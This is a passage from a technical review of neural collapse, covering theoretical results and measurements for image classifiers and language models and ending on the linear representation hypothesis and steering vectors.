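In a real network, the lower layers need weights to move a representation, and how large those weights must be depends on the data. This could shift the optimum away from the simplex frame. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that for certain architectures this shift disappears as depth increases.

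Their theorem covers residual networks and transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. Each block in these networks adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. In the simplest case, where each block (in a transformer, each feed-forward sub-block) has one linear layer and the strength of weight decay doesn't depend on depth, all global optima are approximately collapsed. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance from perfect collapse shrinks as 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, so halving it takes about four times as many blocks. The result holds for cross-entropy and squared error under a weak assumption about the data, which is that the training inputs are distinct or, for transformers, that identical contexts have identical labels.

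Suppose a one-dimensional residual network has to multiply its input by e², about 7.4. A single block computes (1 + x) times its input, so it needs x = 6.4, and the weight decay penalty is proportional to x², about 41. A hundred blocks can each multiply by 1.02, and their squared weights add up to about 0.04. Likewise, with enough blocks, a residual network can move every training example to its ideal position with almost no weight decay penalty. This leaves the penalty on the readout weights, as in the unconstrained features model.

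The trick works less well with two linear layers per block. Each block then multiplies by 1 + x², so x has to be about √(2/L), and the sum of the squares stays roughly constant as L grows. Súkeník and colleagues still prove collapse, but only if weight decay below the readout shrinks faster than 1/log L as the network gets deeper. They also give a dataset for which collapse fails under constant weight decay. Standard transformers have two linear layers in each feed-forward sub-block, and people don't normally weaken weight decay with depth, so the theorem doesn't cover this very common setup.

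To see whether the effect appears at ordinary depths, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews labelled by sentiment. After 5,000 epochs, the deeper networks were closer to collapse on all three measures, in roughly the steady proportion the theory suggests. The film-review results include only the runs that converged.

Theorems about optima don't describe most of the training path. The depth theorem doesn't establish that gradient descent reaches a global optimum, or how long it would take. Zhu and colleagues' result about saddles doesn't establish this either, because it assumes that each representation can move independently. In a real network, changing a weight to move one cat's representation also moves those of the other cats, the dogs and the trucks. Súkeník and colleagues report the criticism that the simplified model's gradient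 dynamics are inconsistent with those of a whole network. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether the clusters tighten before the means spread out, or what a checkpoint looks like halfway through training, so both have to be measured.

### What trained classifiers do

Papyan and colleagues made the first large set of measurements in 2020. They trained a VGG, a ResNet and a DenseNet on each of seven datasets, ranging from MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Training lasted 300 epochs for ImageNet and 350 for the rest. They defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images can make a perfect score unattainable.

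In the 21 combinations of dataset and network, the measurements moved towards collapse, and within-class variation kept falling well after the training error reached zero. These experiments used favourable conditions, with equal class sizes, weight decay, one-hot labels and no data augmentation (random changes to the images during training).

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, pointed out that "collapse" could refer to the training data or to new data, and they defined two versions for new data. Weak test collapse means that every new example lands on one of K points, and strong test collapse means that each also lands on the point for its most likely class.

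Both definitions require collapse at every training set size, given enough training steps. The strong version is therefore impossible in practice, since a network trained on ten images would have to place all future images correctly. The weak version is at least possible, because added layers could replace each representation with a code for the predicted class.

Hui and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each. Within-class variance on the training data became small in many cases, though not always close to zero on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) or STL-10. It never became negligible on test data. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed neither the weak nor the strong form of test collapse.

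They then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test representations clustered more tightly and the training representations less tightly. The second trend may be partly due to when they stopped training, which was at a fixed loss of one millionth rather than after unlimited time. But the networks researchers use also stop training at some point, and among those, tighter training clusters can be a sign of too little data.

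### Collapse on a handful of old examples

This difference between training and test data matters when a network learns one group of classes and then another, often forgetting the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, which mixes a few stored old examples into the new training data. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) compared the network's own predictions for old classes with those of a linear probe trained on its frozen representations. A small store of examples was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable, but the network's own readout needed a much larger store to classify them well.

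Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to collapse. The few stored examples cluster tightly around their own averages, so they occupy fewer dimensions than the full population of old examples. Many readouts classify the stored examples perfectly, but most of them put the boundary in the wrong place for the rest. The stored examples' averages also lie too far out. When the researchers fitted a standard linear classifier to the representations, its accuracy fell if they replaced the true averages with those of the stored examples, and also if they left out the true covariance.

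Without replay, an old class comes to resemble a class the network has never seen. Once training moves to new classes, the old class means lose nearly all their component in the space spanned by the current class means. Some methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs use the same property, flagging an input whose representation has only a small component in that space. Collapse can therefore help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs, even though it discards distinctions that might matter for those inputs. This evidence concerns class averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on every image.

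Weight decay has two opposing effects on what remains of an old class. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, gradient updates stop affecting the directions outside the current classes' space once the readout has aligned with the class means. Weight decay then shrinks the old class means in those directions by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With their CIFAR-100 values of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, this part of the class means halves about every 69,000 steps. But weight decay also limits the growth of the current class means, which would otherwise add scatter to the old classes and make them harder to separate.

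Class imbalance also occurs here, because the old classes have only a few stored examples each and so become a minority. Sampling the old and new tasks equally in each batch prevented the old classes from merging and preserved the overall frame.

### Finer classes inside a collapsed one

A class whose representations seem to have collapsed to a single point can still have structure inside it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels. By the usual measurements, the network's representations collapsed to five clusters in a simplex frame, but at a finer scale each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

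To find out how much information remained, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu projected the representations of each coarse class to two dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the original representations, using these groups as labels. It reached over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The method used the number of hidden classes and a final step to match the groups to classes, but it didn't use individual ten-class labels.

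This is compatible with a small NC1, because NC1 measures the size of the remaining variation, while a probe depends on how orderly that variation is. Suppose two coarse classes are 1 apart, and one of them contains airplanes and dogs, whose means are 0.02 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.002 around each. The variance within that coarse class is only about 0.0001. Yet a boundary halfway between airplanes and dogs is five standard deviations from either mean, so a linear probe would almost never confuse them.

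The finer structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs. It also appeared in a DenseNet but not in a VGG network, so it depends on the architecture. The learning rate and weight decay affected its strength.

Merged classes also separated more clearly when they were less alike. With the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which put similar things together, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs were mixed with lobsters. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the classes within a group separated much more clearly.

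They also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The representations first formed ten clusters, following the visible differences between the photographs, and later moved towards twenty. The ten-class pattern was fainter by the end but still present. In both experiments, the structure of the images appeared before that of the labels. The unconstrained features model can't predict this order because it doesn't include the images.

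The leftover structure may not be enough for a new task. Hui and colleagues note that if a network trained to separate animals from objects collapsed completely on new data as well, no classifier using its representations could exceed 20% accuracy on ten equally common classes, five in each group. Real networks don't collapse that far, so Hui and colleagues trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell animals from objects, then retrained checkpoints from different stages of training on the finer classes. The more collapsed checkpoints ended with lower accuracy.

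The comparison can't fully separate collapse from training time, since the checkpoints came from different points in training and a network may specialise in other ways as it trains. The finding doesn't contradict the 93% result. "Animals" is a natural group, unlike "airplane or dog", and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found less of the finer structure in natural groups. Hui and colleagues also retrained the whole network, so their test measures both how good a starting point the checkpoint is and what a probe could read from it.

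### Does collapse cause good generalisation?

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves generalisation and robustness. After training error reached zero, test accuracy rose by a mean of 0.50 percentage points and a median of 0.35 by the last epoch. It rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The exceptions were a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and two of the three networks on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 0.96 points for the ResNet and 2.66 for the DenseNet.

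These figures are weak evidence that collapse caused the improvement. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the best test result in the last epoch, which favours the last epoch in any comparison with an earlier one. They also cut the learning rate twice during training, which can improve accuracy by itself.

The evidence on robustness has a similar weakness. Robustness here is the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction, relative to the size of the image. It grew by 0.245 on average over the same period, but the median increase was only 0.025, so a few combinations account for most of the average increase.

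A network can collapse on its training data without generalising well. The optimum of the unconstrained features model is the same whether the labels are correct or random, because the model doesn't include the input. Zhu and colleagues trained large networks on randomly generated labels and found that they collapsed too. Such a network has memorised its training set and learned nothing that could help it label new images.

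Collapse isn't necessary for good test performance either. Hui and colleagues point to networks that see each training example at most once. These networks don't fit their training data closely enough to collapse, but earlier experiments found that they can perform as well on test data as networks that do collapse.

The better argument for a connection is about new data. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* found that collapse extends to test examples and even to new classes, which would explain why a representation learned on many classes can work for others with only a few examples. Hui and colleagues reply that those results don't meet their definition, which keeps the training set fixed while training time grows. They can both be right, because if the training set covers each class thoroughly, tight training clusters may well mean fairly tight test clusters. When Hui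 and colleagues added data, test variance fell and accuracy improved. They warn against concluding that the lower variance caused the improvement, because a network whose test representations scatter widely will make more mistakes in any case.

Zhu and colleagues intervened on part of the geometry by fixing the readout to a simplex frame from the start and reducing the representation to as many dimensions as there were classes. Test accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and a ResNet-18 needed over 20% less memory. The frame is evidently harmless for these tasks, but ordinary networks end up close to one anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how a network without one would perform. A direct test would vary how tightly the classes cluster while keeping the data, training time and weight decay the same.

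## Do language models collapse?

Language models don't collapse the way image classifiers do. Abrahao measured 14 trained models, and in 13 of them 79–91% of the variance in the representations came from differences between contexts of the same token. Neural collapse would remove this variance. It may remain because collapse is incomplete, in which case larger models or longer training should reduce it. Or it may be information about context that the model can't discard without making worse predictions.

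### Four missing conditions

Next-token prediction lacks all four of the conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. Wu and Papyan illustrate this with the TinyStories dataset, which contains 29,233 different tokens. Their models have between 64 and 1,024 dimensions, far too few for a simplex frame. Token frequencies are very unequal: a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Different tokens can follow the same context. Finally, developers rarely train a language model for more than a few epochs, so training stops long before the terminal phase.

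Ambiguous contexts are the most serious obstacle, because they rule out complete collapse even for an ideal model. A network gives the same text the same representation every time. If a comma follows "Once upon a time" in one story and "there" follows it in another, the same representation belongs to both next-token classes. If each class collapsed to its mean, the two means would coincide, and the network could no longer tell a comma from "there" in any context. This is why the theorem that Súkeník and colleagues proved for deep transformers assumes that identical contexts have identical labels. They point out that this assumption fails in language pretraining and that we should not expect neural collapse there.

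Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that most training contexts are long, and a long context almost never occurs twice. In practice, each long context therefore has only one continuation in the training data, so its label is one-hot. If a model could fit all those labels, theory would again predict collapse.

One experiment trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each input consisted of an ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The model had to output the basic colour and shape, here "red circle". There were two colours, four shapes and 800 inputs. At epoch 30, representations in the largest model were more similar when their labels shared a colour or a shape. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and the representations had moved towards a simplex frame, in which only the exact label matters.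 They moved furthest in the larger models.

Transformers can approach collapse when the labels are unambiguous and the model has enough capacity and training time. A model can memorise 800 inputs, but a large language model is trained on most of its text only a few times. On new text, it also has to spread its probability over several plausible tokens, even if every long context in its training data appeared only once.

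### The geometry of ambiguous contexts

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) examines what representations should look like if they can't collapse. It merges all repetitions of a context into one example with a soft label, which lists how often each token came next. It then applies the unconstrained features model and lets the weight decay shrink towards zero.

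In this limit, the matrix of scores splits into two parts. One part grows without bound and separates the tokens that sometimes follow a context from those that never do. It depends only on which tokens occur after each context, not on how often. The other part stays finite and sets the probabilities among the tokens that do occur. For any two of them, z and z′, it satisfies

(w_z − w_z′)·h = log(p_z / p_z′)

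where h is the context's representation, the w's are readout rows and the p's are the observed frequencies.

Because the first part grows and the second doesn't, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. Suppose that only a comma and "there" can follow two contexts, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 after one context and 0.5 each after the other. The log ratios are 1.10 and 0. If the two readout rows differ by a vector of length 1, the representations must stay 1.10 apart along it. As the part they share grows from length 2 to length 20, the cosine between them rises from 0.88 to 0.998, but the distance that encodes the probabilities remains 1.10.

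For perfectly symmetric data, the theory fully describes how the readout rows and context representations are arranged. If every set of k tokens is the set of possible next tokens for exactly one context, the readout rows form a simplex frame, and each context's representation points in the direction of the sum of its tokens' rows. When k = 1, each context has only one possible next token, and the arrangement is ordinary neural collapse.

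The result is different with four tokens and k = 2. The rows can be (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which form a tetrahedron. The six contexts then point along the positive and negative coordinate axes. For example, the context for the first two tokens points along (2, 0, 0). Two contexts are perpendicular if they share one token and opposite if they share none.

The first token can follow three of these contexts, whose vectors point along the three positive axes. If every context vector has length 1 and the two tokens that can follow each context are equally likely, the class mean for each token has a squared length of 1/3. One-third of the total variance therefore lies between tokens and two-thirds within them. Training is already complete at this optimum, so a large within-token share doesn't by itself show that collapse is unfinished.

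Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer transformer. They trained it on simplified TinyStories text with 104 different tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The cosines among its representations closely resembled those predicted from the data alone. For a 12-layer model trained on 100 stories, the exact prediction required too much computation, so they used the overlap between the contexts' sets of next tokens instead. Representations of contexts with identical sets aligned, and those of contexts with no next tokens in common had low similarity.

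These tests are small because the theory requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, which real language models don't have. The theory also depends on which tokens never follow a context, which is hard to establish from a finite corpus. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that some continuations are absent from the corpus because they are invalid, and others only because of sampling.

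A theorem by Súkeník and colleagues gives some support for applying results about simplified models to whole networks. For very deep transformers with one linear layer per feed-forward sub-block, the global optima approach those of the corresponding simplified model, even when the simplified model's optima aren't collapsed. Their simplified model fixes the length of the representations instead of penalising it.

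Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, looked for similar structure in a larger model. They avoided the shortage of dimensions by analysing a few related tokens at a time. If the tokens are interchangeable across many contexts, such as "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", the optimal readout rows form a simplex frame. If the tokens follow a cycle, such as the days of the week, the similarity between the rows for two days depends only on how many days apart they are. They found approximate versions of both patterns in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model.

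The weekday pattern, in which Monday is as far from Tuesday as from Sunday and further from Thursday, is the stronger evidence because random vectors wouldn't produce it. A simplex frame is weaker evidence because a few random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they are already close to a simplex frame after centring. Neither result measures how much a token's representation varies across contexts, so they can't show whether that variation reflects unfinished collapse or stored context.

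### 230 small models

Wu and Papyan ran the first systematic test of neural collapse in language models. They trained 230 transformers on TinyStories for up to ten epochs, with 1 to 12 layers and 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They calculated each token's class mean and variance from about 470 million positions in the training text and checked agreement with the nearest-mean rule on separate validation text.

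They also compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data, to separate the effect of collapse from that of model size. The last two columns below show how well each property predicted validation loss among those copies. R² is the proportion of the variation in loss that the property accounts for.

| Property | Change with size and training | R² among the 21 copies | p-value |
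|---|---|---|---|
| NC1: variance within tokens | Falls, more with width than with depth | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| NC2: equal lengths | Improves, then levels off | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| NC2: equal angles | Relative variation in the cosines rises | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | Improves fairly steadily | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| NC3: alignment of readout rows with class means | No consistent improvement | 0.32 | 0.006 |
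| Evenness of that alignment across tokens | Improves, mainly with width | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| NC4: agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Mostly rises | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Across models of different sizes, most of these properties improved along with validation loss. This is weak evidence that they matter, since larger and longer-trained models tend to be better in most respects. The 21 copies provide a better test. With seven properties tested, a cautious threshold for significance is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Uniformity, alignment and nearest-mean agreement meet it, but variability collapse doesn't. The copies were small and trained for only one epoch.

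Another problem with the fall in within-token variance is that Wu and Papyan's measurement falls as the representations get longer. They report that the centred class means did get longer with width and training, so some of the apparent tightening is an effect of scale. A unitless measurement would be needed to find out how much remains after accounting for scale.

The evidence on angles is also hard to interpret. Wu and Papyan measure variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average cosine fell to about 0.001 in larger models, and dividing by such a small number can make the ratio rise even if the cosines vary less.

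The readout rows and class means clearly remained misaligned. Their alignment did not consistently improve in larger models, although the degree of misalignment became more even across tokens. The models moved towards some of the properties of neural collapse but did not reach the full set. The results don't show whether more training would have completed the process.

### Where the variance is in finished models

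Abrahao avoids the problem of scale by measuring shares of the total variance. He ran 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and grouped the representations by the token that came next. He kept tokens with at least 50 occurrences and used k-means to sort their class means into ten categories. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

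Σ n_c σ_c² + Σ n_c ‖μ_c − m_k‖² + Σ N_k ‖m_k − μ‖²

The first two sums run over the tokens c, and the last over the categories k. Token c occurs n_c times, with class mean μ_c and variance σ_c² around it. Category k has N_k occurrences and mean m_k, and μ is the overall mean. The three sums measure the spread among contexts of the same token, among tokens of the same category, and among categories. Dividing each sum by the total gives its share of the spread.

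| Model | Within a token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Categories account for only 4–12% of the variance in 13 of the 14 models. The exception is GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on a straight line. Among the 13, the share shows no consistent trend with size, although the largest model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The share also barely changed when he increased the number of tokens from about 500 to more than 24,000, or when he switched to a sample of the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

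The within-token share is calculated before the tokens are grouped, so it doesn't depend on the grouping. The other two shares do depend on it, and k-means forms groups that are far apart relative to their spread. If anything, this makes the categories look more important than they would if the ten groups were chosen another way.

The categories are far from collapse by the standard measure, class-distance normalised variance. Their values range from 2.6 to 9.9, and a value of about 1 is already evidence against collapse. However, Abrahao measured the second-to-last layer, whereas neural collapse is a claim about the last layer.

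Nor do the category means form a regular simplex frame. Their average cosine can't show this either way, because centring fixes it. But weight decay gives a reason to expect unequal lengths. For readout rows w_c with category averages w̄_k, the penalty splits as

Σ ‖w_c‖² = Σ |S_k| ‖w̄_k‖² + Σ ‖w_c − w̄_k‖²

where |S_k| is the number of different tokens in category k. Lengthening the average row of a 100-token category therefore costs ten times as much as doing the same for a 10-token category. If the choice within a category didn't depend on context, and there were only two categories, the optimal lengths would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens.

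Real models show a weaker version of this pattern. Abrahao tested four models with two vocabulary sizes and three numbers of categories, and larger categories had shorter average rows in all 24 combinations. The slope of this relationship on logarithmic scales was between −0.03 and −0.36, whereas the two-category solution predicts −1. The angles between category means were no more structured than those for random groupings matched for token frequency.

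### An information floor

Abrahao also argues that some of the spread within a category has to be there. His proof concerns a category with only two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Given that the next token is one of these, let q be the probability that the model assigns to "he". It depends on the context's representation h through

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·h − c))

where u is the readout row for "he" minus the row for "she", and c is a constant. Let q̄ be the average of q over contexts. The information I that the context provides about the choice is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄:

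I = average of [q log(q/q̄) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q̄))]

It is zero if q is the same in every context. The proof has three steps.

- The divergence is never more than (q − q̄)² / (q̄(1 − q̄)). Averaging over contexts gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄)I, so informative contexts make q vary.
- The curve that turns u·h into q has a slope of at most 1/4. Its output therefore has at most 1/16 of the variance of its input, so Var(u·h) ≥ 16 Var(q).
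- The variance of u·h is at most ‖u‖²D, where D is the mean squared distance of the representations from their average.

Combining these gives the information floor:

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / ‖u‖²

Suppose half the contexts are about a boy, with q = 0.9, and half are about a girl, with q = 0.1. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.368 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The variance of u·h must be at least 16 × 0.25 × 0.368, or 1.47. If u has length 2, D must be at least 0.37. If a model represented all these contexts identically, it would have to give "he" the same probability in each.

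The floor is loose even in this example. If c = 0, u·h must be 2.20 for the boy and −2.20 for the girl, which gives a variance of 4.83, about three times the floor. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the variance would be 21.1 and the floor 2.55. The gap widens because information about a choice between two tokens can't exceed 0.69 nats, but the magnitude of u·h keeps growing as the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

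The title of Abrahao's paper, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, overstates this result. Doubling the length of u cuts the floor to a quarter, so a model with long readout rows could meet the floor with very little spread. Weight decay limits the length of the rows, but the theorem sets no minimum for the spread within a category relative to the distance between categories.

The floor also doesn't apply to the spread within a single token, which is the largest share of the variance. D includes the distance between the means for "he" and "she", so a model could put every context before "he" at one point and every context before "she" at another and still satisfy the floor.

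Ambiguity prevents this in the example. Suppose the boy contexts all share one point, the girl contexts share the opposite point, and the model's probabilities are accurate. "He" then follows a boy context 90% of the time and a girl context 10% of the time, so its class mean lies 80% of the way from the centre to the boy point. The "she" mean lies equally far in the other direction. The variance between tokens is therefore 0.8², or 64% of the total. The remaining 36% is variance within tokens, which comes from the 10% of cases in which the less likely pronoun appears.

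For larger categories, Abrahao only conjectures a similar floor, which he expects to weaken roughly with the square of the number of tokens. For a category of about 500 tokens, the floor would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker than the two-token version.

### Does the spread follow the information?

Abrahao tested the idea on real categories, using four models and four ways of forming categories, including parts of speech. For each category, he estimated how much information the context gives the model about which token in the category comes next, and compared this with the spread of the token means within the category. The correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, and ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 in those with more than ten categories.

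Larger or more varied categories might have both more spread and more information, so Abrahao controlled for the number of tokens in the category, their total frequency, and how evenly the occurrences were divided among those tokens. The remaining correlation between spread and information was about 0.75 when pooled over the four models with 50 categories each, before excluding those with too little data. On the full vocabulary it was 0.77.

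The relationship was weaker or inconsistent for several quantities outside the explanation. Neither the total variance within a category nor the variance within tokens was consistently related to the information. The entropy of the alternatives, which measures their number and evenness without regard to context, predicted the spread of token means only about half as well as the information did. So the spread depends more on how much the context helps to choose between tokens than on how many tokens there are.

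The information estimates come from the same scores that the representations produce, and this alone could create a correlation. Abrahao answers this concern well. When he estimated the information from word counts in the corpus instead, the pooled correlation was still 0.68. For parts of speech, which are comparable across models, the information measured in one model predicted the spread in another for all 12 ordered pairs, with a median correlation of 0.76.

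He also checked the inequality for u·h in 286 pairs of tokens, and it held every time. The proof guarantees this for any set of scores, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation was correct. The median variance of u·h was 21 times its floor. The floor is therefore a poor estimate of a real model's variance, even though pairs with more information had more variance.

We would also expect something like the correlation between spread and information in any model with accurate predictions and a linear readout, whether or not its collapse was incomplete. In the example with "he" and "she", the two class means are far apart when the context strongly favours one pronoun, and they would coincide if the context gave no clue.

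The correlation also concerns only the spread between tokens of a category, which accounts for 4–13% of the total variance. The variance within tokens, which accounts for 79–91%, didn't follow the same pattern. Abrahao suggests that this variance stores context for predicting the probabilities of all the tokens outside the category. This is plausible, but his test doesn't establish it.

### Unfinished collapse or stored context?

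If language models are on their way to collapse but haven't finished, the within-token share should fall as models get larger and train for longer. Abrahao's fully trained models show no such trend with size, and during pretraining the share falls early and then rises again. Wu and Papyan's models do show a trend with size, but on a measurement that depends on scale. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis use an artificial language to show that transformers can keep moving towards collapse for thousands of epochs, but only under conditions that ordinary pretraining doesn't meet.

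The stored-context reading has better theoretical support. Ambiguous contexts make some within-token variance unavoidable, and in the four-token example it makes up two-thirds of the total variance at the optimum. But nobody can yet calculate the optimal share for a real language model, because the model has too few dimensions for the theory to apply and the true next-token probabilities are unknown. If the optimal share for English were 60%, for example, both stored context and unfinished collapse would contribute to the within-token variance of a model at 85%.

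Training models on an artificial language with known probabilities could show how much of the remaining within-token variance is optimal and how much is unfinished collapse. Researchers could vary how ambiguous the contexts are, calculate the optimal within-token share of variance in each case, and train until the loss approached its minimum. If the share settled at the calculated value, the remaining variance would be part of the solution. Any excess that kept shrinking with further training would be unfinished collapse. The measurements should be unitless and taken at the last layer.

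Intervening on an existing model would be more informative than measuring another correlation. Researchers could shrink the variation within each token along directions that hardly affect the predicted probabilities, then along directions that affect them strongly, and measure the loss each time. If removing most of the variance caused almost no increase in loss, that would mean the readout isn't using it as stored context. Researchers would have to choose the directions without using the actual next token, because moving each representation towards the mean for the correct token would add information about the answer.

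Model size is another gap in the evidence. Abrahao's largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and he lists much larger models, instruction-tuned models and languages other than English as unmeasured. Du and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it is hardly larger, and they studied relations among selected tokens, not how the total variance divides.

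## What would confirm or refute the linear representation hypothesis?

The linear representation hypothesis concerns how a model's representations vary across contexts. For example, if a model distinguishes texts about men from texts about women, their representations should differ by the same vector in every context.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it requires only some features to be directions. Supporting examples don't establish much either, because finding a direction for gender in one model doesn't guarantee that the model has one for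 tense, or that another model has one for gender.

### Three meanings of "direction"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three more specific ideas. For gender, they are:

- Subspace: the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and so on for every such pair.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read gender from the representation.
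- Intervention: adding a vector to the representation changes the gender of the output and nothing else.

At the last layer, the subspace version implies the measurement version. If h is the representation and the w's are readout rows, the softmax gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (w_queen − w_king)·h

Suppose the difference between the two rows is a positive multiple of the same vector u for every male–female pair. Then u·h gives the log odds for every pair, up to a positive factor, so u is a linear probe for gender. Because u comes from word pairs that differ only in gender, it can't pick up other factors that correlate with gender in the training texts, as a trained probe can.

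Intervening on a concept requires a different vector from the one used to read it out. To change gender alone, a steering vector s must satisfy s·u > 0, where u is the readout direction for gender, and s·v = 0 for the readout direction v of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

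Suppose that "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" have the two-dimensional readout rows (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The gender direction u is (1, 0) and the French direction v is (1, 1). Adding u to a representation raises the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so the output becomes more French as well as more female. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender but leaves the language unchanged. The vector that changes only gender is therefore 45 degrees from u, the vector that measures it.

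### The causal inner product

The model's predictions don't determine the angles between readout directions. If we multiply every readout row by an invertible matrix A and every representation by the inverse transpose of A, each product w·h stays the same, and so does each probability, but the angles generally change. Park and colleagues conclude that we have no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines to be meaningful. Their argument leaves out weight decay, which penalises squared length and so depends on A unless A preserves lengths. In the unconstrained features model, that penalty is part of the reason the simplex frame arises.

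They instead choose an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles, to fit the meanings of words. It has the form uᵀBv, where B is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The ordinary dot product is the case where B is the identity. An inner product is causal if uᵀBv = 0 whenever u and v belong to causally separable concepts. Constructing one takes four steps.

1. Given such a B, the steering vector for gender is s = Bu. It satisfies s·v = uᵀBv = 0 for every separable concept, and s·u = uᵀBu is positive.
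2. Finding B directly would require directions for a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the projections onto the steering vectors of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.
3. In d dimensions, this still leaves d free parameters. Park and colleagues have no principle for fixing them and use B = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the readout rows.
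4. The same inner product results from centring the readout rows, multiplying them by C^(−1/2), and then taking ordinary dot products. This is called whitening, and it gives the rows equal variance in every direction. After whitening, the measuring and steering vectors for a concept coincide.

For the four words above, C has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). So C⁻¹u is (4, −4), a multiple of the steering vector we found by hand, and uᵀC⁻¹v is 0. Whitening turns the parallelogram formed by the four words into a square.

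Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2: 22 from an analogy test set, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common words and rarer synonyms. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the pair's difference onto it. The pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to one another under the new inner product.

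The directions also worked as probes and steering vectors. The French–Spanish direction, which came from word pairs, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. The most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding the gender steering vector at a strength of 0.2 changed it to "queen", and at 0.4 "king" was no longer among the five most likely words.

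These results are not independent confirmations. At the last layer, adding α times the steering vector changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly α uᵀC⁻¹(w_queen − w_king). This is α times the projection that the word-pair test had already measured, so the intervention was almost certain to shift the odds for pairs that passed that test. The intervention did provide new information about the rest of the vocabulary, since the vector could have made an unrelated word the most likely one.

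The theory also covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that most empirical studies find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

### Categories and hierarchies

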